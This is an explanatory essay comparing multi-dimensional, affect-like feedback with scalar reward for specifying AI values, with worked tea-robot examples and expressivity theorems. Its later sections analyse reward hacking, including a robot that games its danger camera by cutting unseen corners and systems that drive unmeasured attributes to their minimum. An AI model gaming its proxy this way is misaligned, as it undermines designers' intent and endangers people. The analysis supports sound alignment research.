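# Affect-like multi-dimensional feedback compared with scalar reward for specifying values

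## Reward, affect and what "better" would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. In the standard form of the method, designers can specify what the agent should value only through this number, called the scalar reward.

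Since the late 1990s a small group of researchers has tried richer feedback modelled on affect, the family of states that includes emotions, moods, pleasure, pain and bodily urges. Animals get hungry, frightened, disgusted and sore, and these states push behaviour in different directions. A machine could likewise receive several signals at once, perhaps one for danger and another for damage, whether or not it feels anything. We need to define "better" before we can use evidence to judge whether a machine trained this way would end up with better values than one trained on a single number.

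### How a scalar reward teaches

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F". At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings. Over many trials, it learns to switch the heater in ways that earn more reward.

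What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the room is cold and needs three steps of heating before the rewards begin, the first three terms are 0 and the return is 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. A value function is a learned prediction of the return from each state, or from each action in each state. It lets the agent choose heating in a cold room even though heating brings no immediate reward.

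In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent corrects its prediction Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the gap between what the agent predicted and what it now expects after seeing one more reward. Only r brings fresh information about good and bad, and r is one number. A low r might mean that the heater overshot or that somebody opened a window, and the agent has to work out which from the states and actions that low rewards tend to accompany. (Researchers dispute whether one summed number can express every goal at all; Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify the conditions under which it can.)

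Writing down a reward for a thermostat is easy. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate houseguest. People also struggle to put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text, but they can reliably pick the better of two, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. So developers collect such choices and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

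P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score does not change the probabilities. The developers then use the finished reward model in place of the thermostat's simple rule. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts.

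In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) saw the appeal of reward modeling as a division of labour in which people teach the reward model what to achieve and reinforcement learning works out how. However, the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, and optimising it too hard eventually leads to results they don't want. Lambert describes the routine precaution, a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point.

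Multi-dimensional feedback here means a vector reward, which scores different aspects of the same behaviour at the same moment. Process reward models also produce many numbers, but all of them score the same quality at different moments. These models mark every step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect.

### What emotion theory offers a designer

A designer who wants to copy emotion first has to decide what emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) sorts the main theories into categorical, dimensional and componential.

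Categorical theories hold that people have a small set of discrete emotions, each with its own tendency to act. Fear, for instance, prompts avoidance. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (Angkasirisan, 2024) reviews the evidence. Ekman showed photographs of faces to people in New Guinea and elsewhere, including culturally isolated groups, and they recognised the six emotions well above chance. But when later researchers asked Himba people in Namibia to sort faces without giving them any emotion words, they grouped the faces differently from Americans. A meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies also did not find a dedicated circuit for each emotion.

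Dimensional theories describe emotions as points in a space instead of items on a list. The axes are usually valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Fear, for example, is unpleasant and high in arousal. The standard objection is that these axes place anger and disgust close together, although people act on them quite differently.

The third family is appraisal theory, which holds that emotion comes from how a person evaluates a situation. In Angkasirisan's example, a driver stuck in traffic gets angry if they are late for something but barely reacts if they are in no hurry. In *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life*, participants thought of whatever was causing their feelings and rated how important it was, how advantageous it was, how responsible someone else was for it, how responsible they were themselves, whether they could change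 the situation, whether they could cope emotionally, and whether things would turn out as they wished.

These theories suggest different training signals. A categorical theorist would use a separate signal for each emotion, each triggering its own response. An appraisal theorist would supply a list of evaluations of the situation. Valence is already close to a scalar reward. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Rolls' theory of emotion, in which positive valence can come from a reward or from the absence of an expected punisher. An agent with valence as its only channel would be an ordinary reinforcement learner whose reward is called valence.

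Psychology cannot supply the correct number of channels either. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, compare two studies that used the same set of emotional videos but found 27 dimensions and 3 dimensions respectively. The first study asked viewers to choose among 34 emotion categories and kept every dimension that was statistically reliable. The second collected ratings on 28 scales and kept the few dimensions that explained most of the variation. Lin and colleagues regard both choices as defensible. An experiment that gives an agent six emotion channels therefore tests only those six, and if it fails, the choice of channels may be the reason.

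### Three things that share a name

"Affect-like feedback" can mean signals inside an agent, people's emotional reactions, or plain scores for several qualities. The evidence for each is different, and success with one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Built-in signals are the oldest of these. Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers on agents with some form of emotion. Some designers start from bodily needs, such as a battery level, and others from computational models of appraisal. Often they derive the emotion from quantities the learner already computes, such as its value function. More recently, *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) proposed an agent that stores a vector of emotion intensities with every remembered episode. In a new situation, the agent would retrieve the vectors of similar episodes and use them to bias its next action. Borotschnig presents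 this as a thought experiment and reports no trained system.

An agent can treat a person's emotional reactions, such as a smile, a wince or a raised voice, as feedback. Moerland and colleagues distinguish this from emotion in the agent itself. They cite an early grid-world experiment by Broekens in which emotional feedback from a person sped up learning, but they call the literature limited and leave open whether emotion is a workable channel. Emotional feedback can still be an ordinary scalar reward, for example if a smile counts as +1 and a frown as −1.

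Scored qualities, by contrast, provide feedback on several dimensions without emotion. Developers of language models may score an answer separately for helpfulness and safety, or check it against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, which tests multi-dimensional feedback separately from emotion and on far larger systems than most emotional agents. Emotion remains a minor topic in alignment research. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of that field, calls it an "unexpected but intriguing avenue".

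### A robot carries the tea

Suppose a household robot brings a mug of tea from the kitchen to the living room. It makes the trip in half the usual time, but takes the last corner too fast and spills near-boiling tea within a few inches of a visitor's arm. Nobody gets hurt, and the tea arrives hot. The owner gives the trip 6 out of 10.

Suppose the owner also fills in separate readings for goal progress, danger, contamination and blame. Goal progress covers the ordinary task. Danger and contamination correspond to the functions of fear and disgust in the categorical view. *Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations* gives these functions as protection from harm and avoidance of toxins. Blame comes from appraisal theory. In *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, people rated episodes of anger and disgust highest on another person's responsibility, so who caused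 an event matters to how people react. The table compares the near-scald with three other invented trips. The single mark for each trip is goal progress minus half the danger reading and half the contamination reading.

| Trip | Goal progress | Danger | Contamination | Robot's share of blame | Single mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, near-scald at the corner | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Fast, near-scald after the visitor stepped back into the robot | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
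| Slow and safe, tea lukewarm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Fast and safe, in a mug somebody had already used | 10 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

All four trips score 6. The robot cannot determine from that score alone whether to slow down at corners, speed up in the hallway, pick a clean mug or change very little. The separate readings indicate a different correction for each trip.

A scalar learner could still learn that taking corners fast near people earns low marks. The robot's state includes its speed and its distance from people, so the pattern would show up over several hundred trips. Having only a single mark makes this learning slower, which is a serious drawback when people are nearly scalded along the way. Longer training would not remove the other problem, compensation, because under the owner's formula one extra point of progress always offsets two extra points of danger.

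Something similar happens with real training data. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, studied image generators that learn from people's choices between two pictures. The losing picture can still be better in some respect, such as matching the requested description more closely. Training on the overall choice then pushes the generator away from that picture's good features along with its bad ones. In the tea example, if the fast trip loses to a slower and safer one, training on that result discourages the direct route and the hot tea as well as the reckless cornering. The paper's remedy is to give the model, during training, the result of the comparison on each quality separately.

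### Two tests and a fair comparison

"Better" will mean two things. The first is less reward hacking, which is raising the proxy reward while doing worse on the intended goal. To detect it, researchers need to compare the proxy with an independent check on the goal. Leike and colleagues mention automatic scores for translation quality, which measure quality poorly and give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes reward hacking as the exploitation of "low-dimensional shortcuts". That is a reasonable guess about the cause, but the description comes close to making it true by definition, when it should be tested by experiment. A separate danger channel may close one shortcut, but it is also another proxy that the system can game. For example, if the robot's danger reading comes from a ceiling camera, the robot could learn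 to cut a corner that the camera does not cover, which would lower the reading without making visitors safer.

The other test is whether the feedback improves value generalisation, meaning how far values learned in training still guide behaviour correctly in new situations. A robot that trained among adults might meet a crawling toddler, or carry hot oil instead of tea. If it drops the pan because the floor is slippery, that is a failure of skill, but if it swings the pan over the toddler's head because it never lost marks over low objects, its values have failed to generalise. A learned sense of danger might generalise better than a learned total, but this is a hypothesis. Borotschnig, who is sympathetic to artificial emotion, warns that links between emotions and actions may depart from human expectations once conditions shift. A robot could also pass one test and fail the other, for example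 by never gaming its marks at home but behaving badly in a nursery.

Faster learning counts as neither. This rules out more of the literature than one might expect, since Moerland and colleagues list the benefits of emotional agents as learning efficiency, better communication with people and a way to test theories of emotion.

Even if the robot with four readings does clearly better on one of the tests, that could be simply because it had more information. In the table, its readings include blame, which the owner's formula leaves out of the other robot's single mark. A same-information comparison removes this doubt. The scalar learner receives a number built from the same four readings, for example with danger and contamination scaled by the robot's share of the blame. The near-scald at the corner then scores 10 − 4 × 0.9 = 6.4, and the one that the visitor caused scores 10 − 4 × 0.1 = 9.6.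 Both robots get the same number of trips and equally careful tuning. If the robot with separate readings still does better, the improvement comes from keeping the dimensions apart. If the gap closes, the extra information explains the earlier result, and a better formula would have done just as well.

A researcher can make any vector reward look good by comparing it with a badly weighted sum, so a fair test also tunes the weights or tries several. Comparisons based on human judgments can be unfair too, because one choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while separate choices on four qualities carry up to four. A model trained on the four can therefore have more information, regardless of how it combines them. When an agent computes fear from its own value function, the fear adds no information about what the designers want, so any advantage must come from how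 the agent uses the information it already had.

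## What several rewards can express that one number cannot

A better formula for the tea robot's single mark might have worked as well as four separate readings. Whether such a formula always exists is partly a mathematical question, and reinforcement learning researchers disagree about how much the mathematics shows.

### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability that people associate with intelligence. In one of their examples, a squirrel tries only to minimise hunger, but to do that well it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the spot. They distinguish this claim about what an agent would learn from pursuing one goal from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that a scalar reward can represent any goal.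 But they also write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and both cautious and adventurous attitudes to risk, and they treat learning from several objectives as a special case.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one. They also argued that weighted sums miss some good compromises, that no scalar can represent strict priorities, and that an agent that receives only a total cannot adjust quickly when its goals change. They cited animals' many drives as further support, but *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that having many drives proves little, because a fixed formula can combine any number of them into one scalar.

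Vamplew and colleagues are right that several rewards are more general than one, but an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for combining them before it can act. How much the extra generality matters depends on which of these rules a single number can reproduce.

### Three policies for the tea robot

Suppose the robot can follow one of three policies for a whole day, and the owner scores the day on task and safety. Under policy A, the robot rushes every trip and scores (10, 0). Under policy B, it stays parked in the kitchen and scores (0, 10). Under policy C, it carries the tea at a moderate pace and scores (4, 4).

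A weighted sum puts weight w on the task and 1 − w on safety, so A gets 10w, B gets 10(1 − w), and C gets 4 whatever the weight. C beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats B only if w is above 0.6, so no weight makes C win.

All three policies are on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be beaten on one score without losing on another. On a graph with task on one axis and safety on the other, C sits in a dent, below the straight line from A to B. Choosing by weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right until it touches a point. The weights set the ruler's angle, but at every angle it touches A or B before it reaches C. Vamplew and colleagues made this point when they wrote that no linear weighting favours solutions in concave regions of the front.

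Scoring each day by the lower of its two marks picks C, which gets 4 while A and B get 0. But the robot could also toss a coin each morning and follow A on heads and B on tails. Its averages would be (5, 5), which beats C on both marks, although on any given day it would be either dangerous or useless.

| Policy | Average task and safety | Equal weights | Minimum each day, then average | Average first, then minimum |
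|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rush | 10, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: stay parked | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C: moderate pace | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) call a rule "inner" if it applies within each episode and "outer" if it applies to averages across episodes. The inner minimum picks C and the outer minimum picks the coin toss. A designer who adds a safety channel and takes "the minimum" has not fully specified what the robot should do, because under an outer rule reckless days and idle days can still offset each other.

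Averaging two behaviours can also lose rewards that each would have obtained alone. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat that knows two good routes to a big cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes may send the rat straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small ones. A rat that combined the goals before planning a route would collect all three. A designer who averaged a behaviour trained for fear with one trained for curiosity would run the same risk.

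A single reward can also lead the robot to pick C. Each evening, the owner could give it only the lower of the day's two marks, and a scalar learner trained on that number would settle on C. The limitation therefore comes from combining the marks in a fixed weighted sum, which is only one way to produce a single number.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the timing of the calculation matters. Suppose C earns its marks one at a time, with four steps worth (1, 0) and four worth (0, 1). The minimum at every step is 0, so a robot that received the minimum step by step would get nothing all day. The rule therefore has to apply to the totals, which are (4, 4) and have a minimum of 4.

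### Strict priorities and changed goals

Lexicographic priorities work like alphabetical order. If safety comes first, the robot compares policies on safety and uses their task scores only to break exact ties. Vamplew and colleagues say that no scalar can represent such an ordering, which is true when safety is measured on a continuous scale. For each level of safety, the scalar would need a range of values running from the worst task score to the best, and the ranges for different levels could not overlap. A continuous scale would require uncountably many such ranges, but the number line has room for only countably many.

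This problem disappears when the list of options is finite, because a weighted sum picks the same option as the lexicographic rule once the weight on the top priority is large enough. *VSPO* (2026) contains a short proof. In the example, the lexicographic rule with safety first picks B, and so does maximizing task + α × safety for any α above 1.

But that α works only for these scores. With α = 2, B is worth 20, so if rushing became worth 30 on the task, A would score higher again. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, found the same weakness in a model of agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. As long as the task has some positive fixed weight, raising its value eventually makes the agent break the rule almost every time, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. No gain on the task can outweigh a hard prohibition,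 though Brennan and colleagues also warn that a mistaken prohibition can be harmful.

Keeping rewards separate also helps an agent adapt when goals change. Suppose the owner weights the task at 0.7, so that A, B and C are worth 7, 3 and 4, then lowers the weight to 0.3 when a toddler comes to stay. A robot that has kept separate predictions for task and safety can recompute the values as 3, 7 and 4 and park itself at once, whereas one that stored only the totals can't recompute them. Some multi-objective methods also learn a set of policies in advance, each best for a different trade-off. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe a system in which the agent watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person looks displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what they want and switches to a policy that fits.

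This advantage matters for value generalisation, but it is only an advantage in speed. A scalar learner retrained on the new weights would also end up parked, but it would need new trials with a toddler in the house. The flexibility is also hard to scale, because most existing algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives. Most work considers two to four, so an agent with a separate channel for each of six basic emotions would already strain these algorithms.

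### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The evening mark in the example depends on everything the robot did that day. Most reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Earlier events affect it only if the state records them. Most of the theorems on this subject concern Markov rewards, but people often quote them as if they applied to every scalar reward.

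In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she writes. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is fine as long as Bob sticks to it.

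Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms and can use a mop or a vacuum cleaner in each. Alice wants him to use a different tool in each room, but does not mind which tool he uses where. Bob's reward in one room cannot depend on what he did in the other, so if both of the policies Alice accepts are optimal, mopping and vacuuming must be equally good in each room. But then mopping both rooms is optimal too.

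Two rewards solve this. One counts mopping and the other counts vacuuming. Alice ranks Bob's fixed policies by the smaller total, which is zero if he uses the same tool everywhere. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's general 2022 proof that multi-dimensional Markov rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones. A single reward also works if the state records which tool Bob used last, because Alice can then reward him for switching.

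Such tasks are not rare. For each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random tasks, defining each as a set of acceptable policies. They then used an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward suits all of them. This matters for value generalisation because Alice may need to know exactly where Bob will work before she can write his reward.

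Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when one Markov reward can replace several rewards and the rule that combines them. They required the single reward to rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order, because training rarely finds the best policy and instead selects among flawed ones. They concluded that this is possible only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum.

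Under any Markov reward, a policy's expected return is a weighted count of how often it takes each action in each state, so the single return and the separate returns are all weighted counts of the same events. By linear algebra, if the single return must be equal for any two policies whose separate returns all match, it must be a weighted sum of those separate returns. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which showed under similar conditions that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Apart from degenerate cases, their result means that no single Markov reward can express lexicographic priorities, the outer minimum, or maximising one reward subject to a floor under another.

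The requirement about order matters because, if only the top-ranked policy counts, every fixed deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. The owner could get policy C by rewarding the robot for moving at a moderate pace, but would have to know already that C was the right policy. The robot would also keep moving at that pace during an emergency such as a kitchen fire.

Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns risk aversion. Many people would take 5 points for certain over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by maximising the average of a curved function of the total, such as its square root, which is 2.24 for the certain 5 and averages 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every possible trajectory the same way, their totals can differ only in scale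 and starting point. A designer therefore cannot write a Markov reward whose total is the square root of another's. The exception is an environment simple and well understood enough for the designer to tailor the reward to the trajectories that can occur there, but that reward would not carry over to another environment.

This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. In their set-up, the environment emits the reward and may take the whole history into account, so the reward need not be Markov. For example, they would allow an evening reward equal to the square root of the day's total. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two camps is about whether a reward may depend on history in this way.

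The third theorem covers what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can replace this rule by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. No ordinary reward works in all environments, because those states differ from one to another. Adding channels does not help if they also score only what happens. A useful fear signal might have to react to what could happen next, such as a toddler stepping out from behind the sofa, so the robot would need some model of its surroundings. Skalse and Abate suggest that avoiding risky states, and not only unsafe ones, might work better when an agent moves from a simulation to the real world.

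Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, checking for every pair whether one could express everything the other could. One result supports scalar reward, showing that a function of a single whole-episode return can express just as much as a function of several. The proof chooses the rewards and the discount factor so that every possible trajectory has a different return. The return then identifies the trajectory, and the function assigns it the value the designer wants. This would be impractical for training because nearly identical trajectories could have very different values, leaving the learner without a signal to guide gradual improvement.

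Outer rules can express goals that inner ones cannot, such as "make this happen at least half the time, and don't bother doing better". But in Subramani and colleagues' construction, getting the full power of outer rules requires one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 rewards for a world with 100 states and 4 actions. They conclude that none of the 17 formalisms they compare is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

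### Choosing still takes a ranking

However many readings a robot has, it can do only one thing at a time. To choose, it has to treat some options as better than others. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a ranking of uncertain prospects is equivalent to maximising the average of one number, called a utility. The ranking has to meet four conditions, or axioms, for any prospects X, Y and Z:

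- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then a gamble between X and Z is at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

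This is a powerful reply to Vamplew and colleagues. If the robot's final choices meet the four axioms, then however it arrived at them, there is a single utility that would produce the same choices. Bowling and colleagues show how to turn that utility into a reward. After each step, the agent receives the utility of the history so far minus the utility of the history before the step:

reward for a step = u(history with the step) − u(history without it)

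The rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode. For the inner minimum, u is the lower of the two qualities' running totals. A step that takes the robot from (3, 4) to (4, 4) earns 1, and a step from (4, 4) to (5, 4) earns nothing. A single number can therefore reward the robot only when the lower total rises.

The catch is that this reward depends on the whole history. For a Markov reward to exist, Bowling and colleagues proved, the ranking must also meet a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures and put the same event in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to shrink by a fixed factor γ or stay the same. In symbols, the utility has to break down as

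u(event, then future) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(future)

with γ between 0 and 1. The inner minimum fails this test. Compare a future worth (0, 4) with one worth (1, 0). Both have a minimum of 0, so there is nothing to choose between them. Now suppose the robot has already earned (4, 0). The futures bring it to (4, 4) and (5, 0), whose minimums are 4 and 0. A difference of 0 has become a difference of 4, and no factor does that.

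The inner minimum meets the four classical axioms and has a scalar equivalent, provided the robot can remember its totals. The outer minimum violates one of those axioms, independence. A and B each score 0 under it, so independence requires a coin toss between them to score no more than 0, but the toss scores 5.

The reply from decision theory proves that a utility exists but does not supply one. Vamplew and colleagues argue that it is usually easier to specify several rewards than to design one scalar that captures everything of interest, and no theorem here contradicts them. The fifth-axiom result also depends on how one defines preferring one policy to another. Bowling and colleagues define this as always preferring, from some point on, what that policy has produced so far. Abel and Ho call this a natural view but only one of several, and think that much remains to explore.

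### Which axioms might human values break?

Decades of experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have shown that people's choices break the classical axioms fairly often. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that the goals are inconsistent. That is a fair answer for transitivity, because few people who noticed that they preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would want a robot to follow those preferences.

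Completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked or judged equally good, is more doubtful. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared at all. Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good, because slightly improving one would break a tie but might not make it possible to rank them. The robot still has to do something, but it could ask. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent with separate objectives could notice when it is unsure which trade-off people want, then hand over the decision or shut down safely. An agent could not detect the conflict from a single combined reward.

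Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose someone prefers hot tea to lukewarm tea, and either to scalding a visitor. Continuity implies that, at some tiny probability of a scald, a gamble between hot tea and a scald is exactly as good as lukewarm tea for certain. Many people would deny this if asked, but they also drive to the shops for biscuits, which suggests that they accept very small chances of terrible outcomes in return for minor comforts. A robot that gave safety strict (lexicographic) priority would never leave the kitchen, because every trip adds some danger. What people call an absolute priority may be a very large weight, or a ban on certain acts whatever the odds.

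The strongest argument against scalar reward concerns the independence axiom. Suppose the owner wants as much task as possible while average safety stays at 4 or above. The owner prefers C to A because C meets the safety floor and A does not. If each is mixed equally with B, the mixture with C averages 2 for task and 7 for safety, and the mixture with A averages 5 for both. Both mixtures meet the floor, so the owner now prefers the one with A because it gets more done. Independence forbids this reversal. The best policy is to rush (A) on 60% of days and stay parked (B) on the other 40%, which averages 6 for task and 4 for safety. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* makes this its main argument against scalar reward, using the example of an animal that gathers food within a "survival budget" of risk. Such a goal may have only randomised solutions,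 whereas maximising an expected scalar reward never requires randomising.

A regulator who caps the yearly risk from a factory seems to hold a value of this form. The owner of a tea robot more likely wants a limit on each trip, and would strongly object if the robot made up for three reckless days with two idle ones. A limit on each trip is an inner rule, and one number that takes the whole trip into account can express it.

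Human values surely violate the fifth axiom when the state leaves out the past. A second cup of tea is worth less than the first, a promise changes what the robot ought to do tomorrow, and an apology is welcome after a spill but strange without one. None of these cases requires a second reward, because a single number can be higher for an apology after a spill if the state records what happened.

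## Whether several rewards are harder to game in theory

Several rewards can express goals that a single Markov reward cannot, but they can still be easy to exploit. Even if the tea robot's owner picks the right rule for combining task and safety, the robot could still exploit the camera that produces its danger reading. Theoretical work on when proxies fail in this way shows where extra channels can help.

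### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what the designers care about. If no two policies are related this way, the proxy is unhackable.

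Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so the owner is no worse off even if the robot skips the kitchen.

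That holds only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose robot X cleans the attic every day and nothing else, while robot Y cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. X averages 1 on the attic-and-bedroom proxy and Y averages 0.9, but the true value of X's work is 1 and that of Y's is 1.9. A little randomness makes an otherwise harmless proxy hackable, and most learners act randomly some of the time, if only to explore.

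The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same score, a proxy is unhackable on such a set only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this result, because those sets also contain small adjustments in every direction.

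The theorem holds because the return under a Markov reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each reward defines a direction in the space of these counts. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change in the counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends this reasoning to agents with a faulty model of their surroundings and recovers the theorem as a special case.

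If the proxy adds many components with fixed weights, the total is still a single Markov reward with a single direction, so the theorem applies however many components there are. To rule out gaming, all the measurements and weights would have to be right, or their errors would have to cancel exactly.

A minimum or a veto does not avoid the problem either, if the designer applies it within each episode and then averages over episodes. This follows from a simpler argument that Skalse and colleagues give for policies that can depend on the past. Suppose one policy is best on both the proxy and the true reward, and another is worst on both. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is already hackable. The robot can mix the two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode. Suppose a third policy matches a mixture with 70% of the best policy on the true reward, but only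 a mixture with 50% on the proxy. A 60% mixture then scores higher than the third policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The argument works however the designer scores each episode. It does not cover outer rules, which combine the averages afterwards, but this does not show that they are safe.

The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training would take it or that it would do much damage. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since a dishwashing proxy counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change instead. They also proved that imperfect but unhackable proxies exist for finite lists of policies (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor missing condition).

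Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward, and counts one as hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than some reference policy would. Extra channels could help by this standard, because they may reduce the proxy's errors and so the damage from optimising it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead treats several rewards as rival guesses about one goal, and trains the agent against the whole set of plausible guesses.

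### What the channels leave out

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking results largely from compressing many valued features into one score, but a feature can also be missing before any compression. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, the robot's objective includes only J of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all L.

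In their example, a website's recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The table starts from an invented state with high diversity and well-being, under the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

| State | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True total |
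|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| After maximising revenue + engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| After maximising revenue + engagement + diversity | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |

With two attributes in its objective, the system may do good at first, since it can pass through the best state on its way to the third row, but it doesn't stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of those attributes further to raise one that the objective includes.

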